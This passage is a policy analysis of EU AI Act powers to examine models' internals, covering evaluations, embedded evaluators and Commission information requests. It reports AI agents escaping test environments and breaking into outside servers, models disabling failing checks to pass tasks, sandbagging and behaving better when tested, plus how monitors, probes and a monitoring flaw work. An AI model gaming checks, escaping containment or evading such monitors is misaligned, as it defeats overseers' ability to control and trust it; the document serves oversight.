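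Developers could also try to preserve what monitors can already read. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in capabilities must not reduce scrutability. A duty not to make reasoning less readable without good cause would be easier to meet than a duty to interpret activations, and the Code's reporting duty in Measure 7.5 is already a step towards protecting readability. However, some of the loss of readability seems to come from models becoming more capable, and a company can't easily sell a more capable model that has to write out all its reasoning.

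### How far the evidence supports a duty

The evidence does not support a duty to examine internals for cyber offence or biological or chemical weapons, because fine-tuning a model and then giving it a hard test reveals more about the danger than any current method of reading its activations.

Loss of control is different, because more tests of the same kind don't help much against evaluation awareness. Anthropic has responded by examining internals in successive system cards, which can at least raise suspicions that a transcript would not. If the AI Office asked a competitor how it deals with the same problem, it would be a poor answer to say that it had not examined its model's internals.

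The competitor could have a better answer without examining activations. It could build tests from real tasks, so that they are harder to distinguish from real use, or compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in use. Anthropic also does the latter, and its monitoring of use within the company found Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored responses. Nobody has shown that examining internals finds more than thorough testing and monitoring of this kind.

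The unreliability of internal methods is also a weaker argument against requiring them than it sounds. The best behavioural tool in *AuditBench* missed the hidden behaviour in 42 percent of investigations, and nobody concludes that behavioural testing should be optional. An unreliable method can still be worth using if people treat its results properly. A worrying reading of the activations is a reason to run more tests, even if most such readings turn out to be false alarms. A reassuring reading should count for very little, because the method may have missed the problem. If these methods become compulsory too early, companies could present reassuring readings as proof of safety.

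As of December 2026, the state of the art probably requires a provider of a highly capable model to seriously try to find out whether the model's good behaviour depends on recognising tests. It does not yet require examining the model's internals to do so. That could change quickly if someone repeated the *AuditBench* comparison on frontier models, with sound models mixed in and a stronger investigator, and the white-box tools performed better.

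## The power of authorities to examine a model

Under the AI Act, a company may have to give an authority access to its model's internals even if it has never examined them itself. For high-risk systems, examiners can access the model or its source code only after everything else has failed. For general-purpose models, the Commission can ask for the weights much sooner, and can ask to change what happens inside the model while it runs.

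### High-risk systems

A notified body is an independent organisation, often a private company, that a member state has authorised to check products before they go on the market. When it assesses a high-risk system under Annex VII of the Act, it starts with the technical file. It also gets full access to the training and test data where relevant, and can demand further tests or run its own. Only after these steps can it use point 4.5 to get access to the trained model, "including its relevant parameters". Here, unlike in Annex IV, "parameters" almost certainly covers the weights.

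Point 4.5 allows access only if it is necessary to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements. The notified body must have exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient, and it must give reasons for its request. EU law on trade secrets and intellectual property continues to apply.

Suppose a stadium wants to search its camera recordings for people banned from matches, and the notified body suspects that the system makes more mistakes with women. The notified body can run 10,000 photographs through the system and count the mistakes, so it does not need the weights. It has a better case for seeing them if it suspects that somebody tampered with the training data so that the system ignores anyone wearing a certain pattern. The Act requires protection against such attacks, and ordinary tests might never include the pattern. Gradients, which are computed using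 the weights, show which small changes to a picture would most reduce a match, so they could help the notified body find the pattern.

Few systems in the sensitive uses listed in Annex III will reach this stage. Only biometrics, one of the annex's eight areas, can involve a notified body, and even there a provider can usually avoid one by fully applying harmonised standards. In the other seven areas, providers check their own systems, so a firm can put a CV-ranking tool on sale without outside approval. By contrast, AI in a regulated product is normally high-risk only if product law already requires an outside check. The body that checks a surgical robot, for example, also gets the access in point 4.5.

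Market surveillance authorities examine systems that are already on the market. Under Article 74, providers must give them full access to the documentation and data they need for their task. An authority can obtain source code only on a reasoned request. It must need the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and it must have exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

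Source code may not help an authority much. If an authority suspected the CV-ranking tool of penalising parents and obtained its code, it would find only the steps around the language model. How the model treats the words "parental leave" depends on its weights, and the Act's drafting history suggests that "source code" does not include these. The Commission's 2021 proposal also gave notified bodies access to source code, but Parliament and Council replaced this in Annex VII with access to trained models and parameters, while leaving "source code" in Article 74. A lawyer could still argue that the term includes the weights, since the program is useless without them.

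The EU's general law on market surveillance, Regulation 2019/1020, also allows the authority to buy a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer it, and the AI Act leaves that power intact. If the tool runs on the retailer's own computers, the authority might obtain the weights this way. If the software firm only rents the model, it has no weights to hand over, but the authority can ask the AI Office under Article 75 to enforce access to information about the model. It would be quicker, though, to test this particular suspicion by changing "parental leave" to "travel" in 500 CVs, and Article 74 in effect requires the authority to try that first.

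No authority can check a system against the high-risk requirements until they start to apply, which will be in December 2027 at the earliest.

### Article 92 step by step

The power to examine general-purpose models is already in force. The European Commission's *Article 92*, which reproduces the current text, lets the AI Office evaluate a model on two grounds after consulting the AI Board of member states. The office may check whether the provider complies with the Act, but only if the information it obtained through document requests under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the office.

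The second ground covers only systemic-risk models, and it does not require the AI Office to ask for documents first. For example, the AI Office can examine such a model directly if it suspects that the model hides its abilities, but it has to request documents first if it doubts a small provider's copyright policy.

Before it requests access to a model, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about internal testing and safeguards. A provider that has already studied the suspected problem can present its results, and the AI Office may then decide that it doesn't need access.

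The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can request access to the model through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing. Refusal is an infringement in itself, even if the model turns out to be safe. The general maximum fine in Article 101 applies, so a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for refusing access.

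### The implementing regulation of July 2026

Unlike Article 92, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), dated 20 July, mentions weights. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the Commission's powers began. Under its Article 2, access may include an interface, internal access, source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". It may also include every level of access that the provider's employees have, but is not limited to those levels.

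The regulation does not define "system state". An engineer might use the term for the conversation so far, the model's hidden instructions and connected tools, or for everything in the computer's memory, including activations. Which meaning applies makes little practical difference, because anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, record or change any activation, and calculate gradients.

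The access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, so the Commission could hardly demand a model's weights to check a summary of its training content. The provider may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation, such as limiting an interface to one question an hour. The Commission's decision can set minimum speeds.

The Commission may also have the provider disable any logging that could record what the evaluators do, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. A provider that could read the evaluators' questions would learn what they suspect, and could adjust the model before they finished. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, recommends logging outside evaluators' activity because logs help to detect theft. One solution would be for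 the Commission to keep the only log.

The final text differs from the March 2026 draft in several ways. The table's description of the draft is based on PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) and on *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), which Uuk wrote for the Future of Life Institute.

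| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Logging of the evaluators' access | Provider may have to "disable and remove" it | Provider may have to "disable" it |
| Employees' access | Last item in the list | Included, but not the upper limit |
| Experts' past contracts with providers | Previous 12 months | At least the previous 12 months |
| Experts' declaration of interest | Not required | Required |
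| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |

A Dutch business association, AI & Partners, had objected that the employee standard varies from company to company and asked for access "necessary and proportionate" to the evaluation's objectives. The final text keeps the standard but requires that access be appropriate. The association also complained that providers could not contest the terms of access before complying. Providers still have no special procedure for doing so, though they can ask for more time and raise concerns about the experts. A provider can sue in the EU courts, but it must comply in the meantime unless a court suspends the decision.

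Uuk wanted the regulation to cover versions of a model without safety measures. It does not mention them, but the Commission can ask for access to such versions where employees can use them. He also wanted rules on how long evaluations should last and a duty to publish summaries of the results, but the final text contains neither.

Uuk's main argument for access to weights is that evaluators who have only an interface can miss a model's deliberate underperformance. He cites METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3, which METR described as "not robust to sandbagging". This is good evidence of a gap in interface testing, but weaker evidence that access to weights would close it. Uuk concludes that the evaluators would have needed the model's internal reasoning, and they could read a chain of thought without access to the weights.

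### A model that behaves better in tests

Suppose that a company sells a programming assistant built on a large language model. It complains to the AI Office that in about 8 of 100 repair jobs, the model switches off a failing check instead of fixing the fault. The model's maker reported 1 in 100 from its own tests. The AI Office suspects that the model behaves better when it recognises a test. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

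The evaluators start with an interface. They write 400 repair jobs and prepare each in two versions, a short, tidy one like most published tests and a messy one set in an old project full of half-finished files and irritated emails. The model switches off a check in 4 of the tidy jobs and 32 of the messy ones, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But the messy jobs may be harder, and a model may cut corners when a job is difficult. So the evaluators add a line to the messy jobs stating that this is a test, and the count falls from 32 to 12. Difficulty cannot explain the fall, although any reminder that somebody is watching might have had the same effect.

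The AI Office could stop here for many legal purposes. It has shown that the maker's 1 percent figure doesn't hold for realistic work, and it can ask for better tests without knowing the cause.

To learn more about the cause, the evaluators need activations. They record them for 1,000 jobs known to be tests and 1,000 known to be real, and train a probe, a simple formula that multiplies each activation by a learned number and adds up the results. The probe correctly classifies 95 percent of new jobs. It might only have learned to detect tidiness, so the evaluators try it on untidy tests and tidy real jobs, where it is still right 85 percent of the time. The activations therefore contain information about whether a job is a test, but the model may not use that information.

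To find out whether the model behaves better because it recognises tests, the evaluators can alter its activations. They rerun the 400 tidy jobs and subtract the pattern that the probe detects. The model now switches off a check in 28 jobs instead of 4. When they subtract a random pattern of the same size, the count is 5. With the probe's pattern subtracted, the model still repairs about as many programs as before, so the change has not simply damaged it. This is fairly good evidence that recognising tests had restrained the model. The pattern could still include something else, such as a general tendency towards caution, and tools of this kind have a mixed record, so the AI Office should have a second team repeat the work.

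The result is most useful for behaviour that nobody can observe in real use, such as a model copying itself to another computer. The evaluators could run the maker's tests for such behaviour with the pattern suppressed. If the model then tried to copy itself, the maker's reassuring results would lose most of their value. Evaluators with access only to an interface might never have discovered this.

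The three methods need very different resources. These are rough estimates for a model with 400 billion weights.

| Method | Access | People | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing behaviour | An interface, with the maker's logging off | Two or three people who can write realistic jobs | Ordinary computers |
| Reading activations | Weights, or the maker's servers with recording enabled | An engineer who can run very large models and a researcher who knows probes | At least ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold the weights |
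| Altering activations | The same, with permission to change values during a run | The same people, plus a second team to check the result | The same chips, with software that can intervene between layers |

Storage is also a problem. With 100 layers and 10,000 activations in each, the model produces a million values for every fragment of text, or 2 megabytes at two bytes per value. One job of 5,000 fragments would fill 10 gigabytes, and the 2,000 jobs used to train the probe would fill 20 terabytes. The evaluators would probably record only the last fragment of each job, which would reduce the total to 4 gigabytes but could miss something earlier in the text.

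If the AI Office has no such hardware, it can ask to use the maker's. It would then depend on the maker's engineers to set things up, and would need to check that the model on those servers is the one customers use.

### Whether a power to look encourages understanding

The maker in this example could comply with every request without having recorded an activation. It must provide the weights, the servers and enough speed, while the evaluators must interpret what they find. The Commission can fine it for withholding access but not for being unable to explain the model. Under the compliance test, Article 92 doesn't require a provider to understand its model.

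The power to examine a model may still give its provider a reason to study the model's internals. A provider that expects the AI Office to train a probe would want to know the result first, so that it can fix the model or prepare an answer. If the evaluation leads to preliminary findings, the provider may have only 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. A provider without its own interpretability researchers would struggle to show in that time that the probe had picked up something harmless.

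The same power can also discourage makers from studying a model's internals, because the AI Office can request the notes of such a study under Article 91. Article 101 allows fines for intentional or negligent infringements, and a maker that found a problem and released the model anyway will look worse than one that never knew. A lawyer might therefore advise against commissioning the study. That advice is dangerous for systemic-risk models, because Article 55 requires the maker to assess the risks, and failing to investigate an obvious one could be negligent. But a maker that relied on thorough behavioural tests has a decent defence as long as the state of the art doesn't require examining internals.

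The strength of the incentive also depends on how likely an inspection is and what the inspectors can do. If there are ten makers of systemic-risk models and the AI Office carries out one evaluation of this depth a year, each maker can expect one every ten years. If the AI Office only ever examines models through an interface, preparing for an inspection gives a maker no reason to study activations.

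So far, incidents seem to have given companies a more pressing reason than the Act to study the internals of their models. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke several times in summer 2026 with Goodfire, a startup that tries to work out why models behave as they do. At the time, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company.

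### Staff and outside experts

The AI Office may not have enough staff for many deep evaluations. In May 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) described it as "significantly underresourced relative to its mandate". The unit for systemic-risk models had few staff, and even fewer outside evaluators were qualified to assess the most advanced models. Christoph cites a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. He also notes that the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, had more staff than the AI Office and years of experience with competition cases. The Digital Omnibus has since given the AI Office additional systems to supervise.

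Recent work inside AI companies gives an idea of the effort involved. Charnock and colleagues describe two cases:

- In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system with which Anthropic monitors its own AI agents.
- In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. They had planned two days on site and needed six. Using AI to help analyse some 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries cost roughly $400,000.

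Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a third, longer project, in which six of Apollo's people will work within OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them or their successors. That is two person-years of work on one question at one company. Doing the same at ten companies would take 20 people a full year.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to make up for a lack of staff. It can issue a call and keep a standing list, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It must take into account any contracts an expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Past ties count against an expert but do not automatically disqualify them. This rule is awkward because many of the people who know how to examine the internals of the largest models work for the companies that make them. Uuk proposed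 letting experts come straight from those companies until August 2028, with stricter rules after that, and barring experts from joining a provider for a year after their appointment. The final regulation includes neither the transition period nor the bar.

Embedded projects could make the shortage worse. An organisation that works within OpenAI under contract this winter would find it harder to show its independence if the Commission wanted it to evaluate an OpenAI model in 2027.

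The AI Office is also developing criteria for the outside evaluators that providers themselves hire under the Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* records that the Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026. It plans to score evaluators on their qualifications and on their independence from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The participants responded positively but raised concerns, including about how to score financial independence. The AI Office published its views in October and may change them as the field develops. A public score would make it harder for a provider to choose a weak evaluator, but an evaluator with no experience of model internals could still score well unless the criteria required it.

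### Embedded evaluations

In January 2027 the AI Office will hold an online workshop on embedded evaluations. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, describes these as evaluations in which qualified outsiders get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. It asks what access would suit each purpose, whether evaluators should stay continuously or visit at intervals, who could grade them, and on what grounds a provider might redact or delay their reports.

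The case for embedding evaluators is that much of the danger arises before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is trying to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument is sound. A company can use a model internally for months before release, and during that time the risk also depends on how well the company monitors the model.

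The GovAI paper, which the AI Office cites as an example, would give evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. It recommends that they work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Charnock and colleagues also argue that working on site is safer for the provider. Remote access to weights or activations requires sending credentials over the internet, where attackers could steal them, whereas evaluators on site can use the company's own devices in a secured room. However, evaluators on site will overhear and see things outside their task.

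METR's work at Anthropic is the paper's best evidence that embedding outside evaluators in a company reveals things other tests miss. METR found that changing a single setting made the company's monitoring system misclassify the activity of AI agents, and much of that activity would probably have escaped monitoring as a result. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. But the flaw was in the software around the model, and METR did not need activations to find it. To assess a model's alignment, too, the paper mostly suggests examining the model's written reasoning, its training environments and versions saved during training.

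Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), also cited in the call, proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute a developer's specific safety claims. If a developer claimed that its model behaves the same in tests and in real use, the evaluation with the 400 repair jobs would test that directly. This approach could push developers to gain more insight into their models, because they would need some evidence for claims about a model's inclinations, but it could also lead them to claim very little.

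The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have editorial control, protection against retaliation, and access equivalent to that of a company's "own highly privileged employees", except to customers' data. The Commission can already demand employee-level access by law when it evaluates a model, whereas embedded evaluators depend on what a company agrees to. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, the evaluation group Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant. Apollo has, however, secured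 the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

The workshop cannot create new duties, but the European Commission wants to learn about "state-of-the-art embedded evaluations" from it, and several commitments in the Code depend on the state of the art. If the AI Office came to regard embedding as part of the state of the art, a signatory that did not embed evaluators might have to justify that. The call's examples of possible access include internal-only models, training data, deployment logs and incident records, but not weights or activations. Embedded evaluation could therefore become normal practice without anyone examining how a model computes its outputs.

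## The first information requests to AI developers

As of 6 December 2026, no decision ordering access to a model under Article 92 had become public. The Commission has instead begun with Article 91, which lets it request documents and information. Since August, it has used that power to ask developers about copyright, security and agents that broke out of their test environments. More recently, it has asked whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

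### How Article 91 works

The Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the documentation that the provider must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and for any additional information needed to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

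The first letters were titled "Simple request for information" (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request, and a company that ignores that one too risks a fine (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

The AI Office can check a developer's compliance under Article 92 only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, so an incomplete reply to an information request makes such a check more likely.

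However, a company can only supply information it has. If the AI Office asks why an agent attacked someone's servers, "we do not know" may be a correct answer. The AI Office could then ask whether the company has assessed its risks as Article 55 requires, but that would be a separate complaint from failing to supply information.

### The requests of August 2026

The Commission sent the first requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Euractiv reports that the Commission wrote to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions.

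Some makers of the most advanced models also received questions about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President responsible for technology, did not name them. She told Euractiv that the Commission had left out some providers because it had already been in close contact with them for months. The questions covered three subjects:

- **Security.** The Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people, or an AI, from stealing the model. In October Virkkunen added that the questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.
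- **Outside evaluation.** Companies had to describe how much access they give external evaluators and what they do with safety recommendations from outside.
- **Monitoring.** The Commission asked how companies monitor the use of a model after its release.

The second subject comes closest to model internals because it covers who may look inside the model. A company that gives evaluators only an ordinary interface would have to say so, and the AI Office could compare its answer with its competitors' answers. But a company can answer without having looked inside the model itself.

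### The incidents and the questions that followed

Two incidents in the summer led to more pointed questions. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. A recent Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that on 31 July, two days before enforcement began, senior Commission officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks.

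By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies about the attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. It is unclear how much of this was new. When Virkkunen described the requests in Dublin on 14 October, she named neither company and listed the same three subjects as in August.

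The November questions are better documented. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* states that the two companies had to report every instance in which their models breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. The 60-member scientific panel contributed questions.

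The Commission also wants information about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to the news outlet Rapporteur, as summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). This request is not in the Commission's own account, but it is plausible, since the panel had held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control and the monitorability of models.

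Bloomberg then reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The reply more or less rules out an unpublished Article 92 decision against either company over these incidents, but not one against another company.

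### How much insight the requests call for

| Request | What the Commission wants to know | Level of insight |
|---|---|---|
| August, more than 30 companies | How they comply with copyright rules | Documentation |
| August, some makers of the most advanced models | How they prevent theft and escapes | Documentation |
| August, the same companies | What access outside evaluators get | Documentation, though the access described may include internals |
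| August, the same companies | How they monitor use | Documentation |
| October and November, OpenAI and Anthropic | Which models breached containment, and whether the EU was affected | Documentation, based on logs |
| November, the same two | What they have changed since | Documentation, though a good answer requires some idea of the cause |
| November, the same two | Whether new models are harder to monitor | Documentation, based on behavioural tests. Access to internals can help |

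Developers can answer all of these requests with documentation, the second of the five levels. None of the published descriptions mentions a demand for activations or for an account of the computations behind the attacks.

A company asked for "all instances" can report only the incidents it has found. A company with poor logs will report fewer than a careful competitor, and may look safer as a result. The AI Office therefore needs the answers about monitoring to interpret the answers about incidents.

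The question about changes has a similar weakness, because the right change depends on the cause. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a separate panel that the UN General Assembly established, gives two readings of the Hugging Face incident. It draws the immediate lesson that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, and raises the graver worry that current training methods can give agents aims of their own, so that they deliberately break safety rules and hide it.

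If only the first reading is true, closing the route to the internet is a good response. If the second is also true, the agents still have the same inclinations and will come across another open route sooner or later. A company could truthfully list many improvements to its network without addressing the second reading. Ruling that reading out would take evidence about the model, possibly including its internals, and the Code's duty to analyse root causes does not clearly require that either.

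### What a company must know to say whether its model is harder to monitor

The question is vague unless it specifies what the monitor has access to and what it is meant to detect. A monitor may have access only to an agent's actions, or also to its chain of thought, or to its activations. A new model can be harder to monitor using one of these sources but no harder using the others.

Suppose that a company instructs an old and a new model to copy a password file while they do some ordinary programming. It collects 500 runs from each in which the model did so. It sets every monitor to raise a false alarm in 1 of 100 innocent runs, since a monitor that flagged everything would catch all 500 and prove nothing. (The figures are invented.)

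| What the monitor reads | Caught, old model | Caught, new model |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 350 of 500 | 345 of 500 |
| Actions and chain of thought | 450 of 500 | 380 of 500 |

The company can now answer that the new model is harder to monitor, mainly because its written reasoning reveals less. Reading the reasoning added 100 catches with the old model and adds 35 with the new one. The company learned this without recording any activations, so behavioural evidence is enough to give that answer truthfully.

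The company would need more evidence than this test provides to answer no truthfully. The models in the test were instructed to misbehave, and a model that misbehaved without instruction might leave different traces. It might also recognise that it was being tested. The company could look at real use instead, but it wouldn't know how many cases its monitors had missed.

It can estimate the number if it has two monitors. Say that in one month the first finds 40 genuine cases and the second finds 30, of which 20 are the same. The second monitor found half of the first one's cases, so it probably finds about half of all cases. Since it found 30, there were probably about 60 in total. Together the monitors found 50, so both missed about 10.

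This works only if the second monitor is no more likely to miss the cases the first one missed than to miss any others. Two monitors that read the same chain of thought fail that condition badly, because both miss any case that leaves no trace in the text, so it never enters the estimate. A monitor that reads activations misses different cases, so it could make the estimate much better even if it were the worse monitor of the two. Access to internals is useful here even without mechanistic understanding, because people can check from the logs whether each flagged case is genuine.

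A careful company would therefore state which behaviours it tested, what its monitors could read and how the results compare with those for its earlier models. Simply answering no would be risky for OpenAI or Anthropic, because the UK's AI Security Institute has published behavioural tests of models from both companies that suggest the opposite. The Commission could fine a company for a misleading answer even if it had broken no other rule. Saying that it had not compared the models would be safer under Article 91, but could raise doubts about whether the company had evaluated them as Article 55 requires.

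The Commission could also ask why a model has become harder to monitor. The model may be able to do more without writing anything down, or it may be leaving things out on purpose. Behavioural tests are less likely to show which explanation is right, but the reported question doesn't cover the cause.

### Whether the Act covers a model under test

Any formal proceedings would have to deal with an objection unrelated to monitoring. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of a model before it reaches the market, and both incidents happened during testing. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the cases raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. Constantin reports that lawyers think the exemption places testing outside the Act's scope.

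Virkkunen disagrees. "The AI Act covers the whole life cycle of these models," she said in an interview reported in *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026).

The Act's text supports the lawyers more plainly, because Article 2(8) explicitly mentions testing. The article makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, a definition that fits poorly when an agent breaks into someone else's servers.

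The Commission can reasonably argue that providers' duty under Article 55 applies before a model's release. The article requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its placing on the market or use. Recital 114 also mentions measures along the model's entire lifecycle. The reference to development would add little if nothing before release counted. A defence lawyer could answer that the duty begins at release and covers only later development of the same model.

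Stanciuc relays a narrower theory from Bloomberg's sources that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The infringement would then be the company's failure to foresee and prevent the attack. This theory fits Article 55 better than treating the attack itself as the offence, though the company would still invoke the exemption.

The two cases may also differ on the facts. The exemption ends when a model reaches the market, so it would not help a company whose escaped agent ran on a model it was already selling. The dispute is a poor excuse for refusing to answer, partly because nobody can say whether the exemption applies until the AI Office knows which model escaped and when it was released.

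If the lawyers are right, the Act does not require a company to find out why an unreleased model attacked someone. The company would have to deal with the matter only once it sold the model, which may be months later.

### Declarations and checks

The requests also depend on companies telling the truth. In an open letter to the European Council, the organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, two members of the European Parliament, and researchers including Stuart Russell object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. According to Uuk's summary, they want the Commission to follow up its information requests with every measure the Act allows, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers claim, for example about computing power and test results.

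Without access to a model's internals, the AI Office could still check much of what the provider reports. Suppose a provider reports that its model completed 41 of 100 simulated break-ins. The AI Office picks 25 of the 100 at random and reruns them on the same version with the same tools. If the report is accurate, it should see about 10 successes. A result of 18 would be very unlikely to occur by chance, and the provider would need to explain the difference. The AI Office could check computing power against hardware records and bills. A claim that a model has no inclination to escape is harder to verify, because repeating the provider's tests would miss whatever the original tests missed.

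The letter is right that the AI Office needs more capacity for this. According to an Agence Europe headline from earlier in the year, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had also hired outside specialists, including METR, to help its regulators spot signs of models evading human oversight. METR is now also one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, so the Commission would have to consider that connection before asking METR to check OpenAI's answers.
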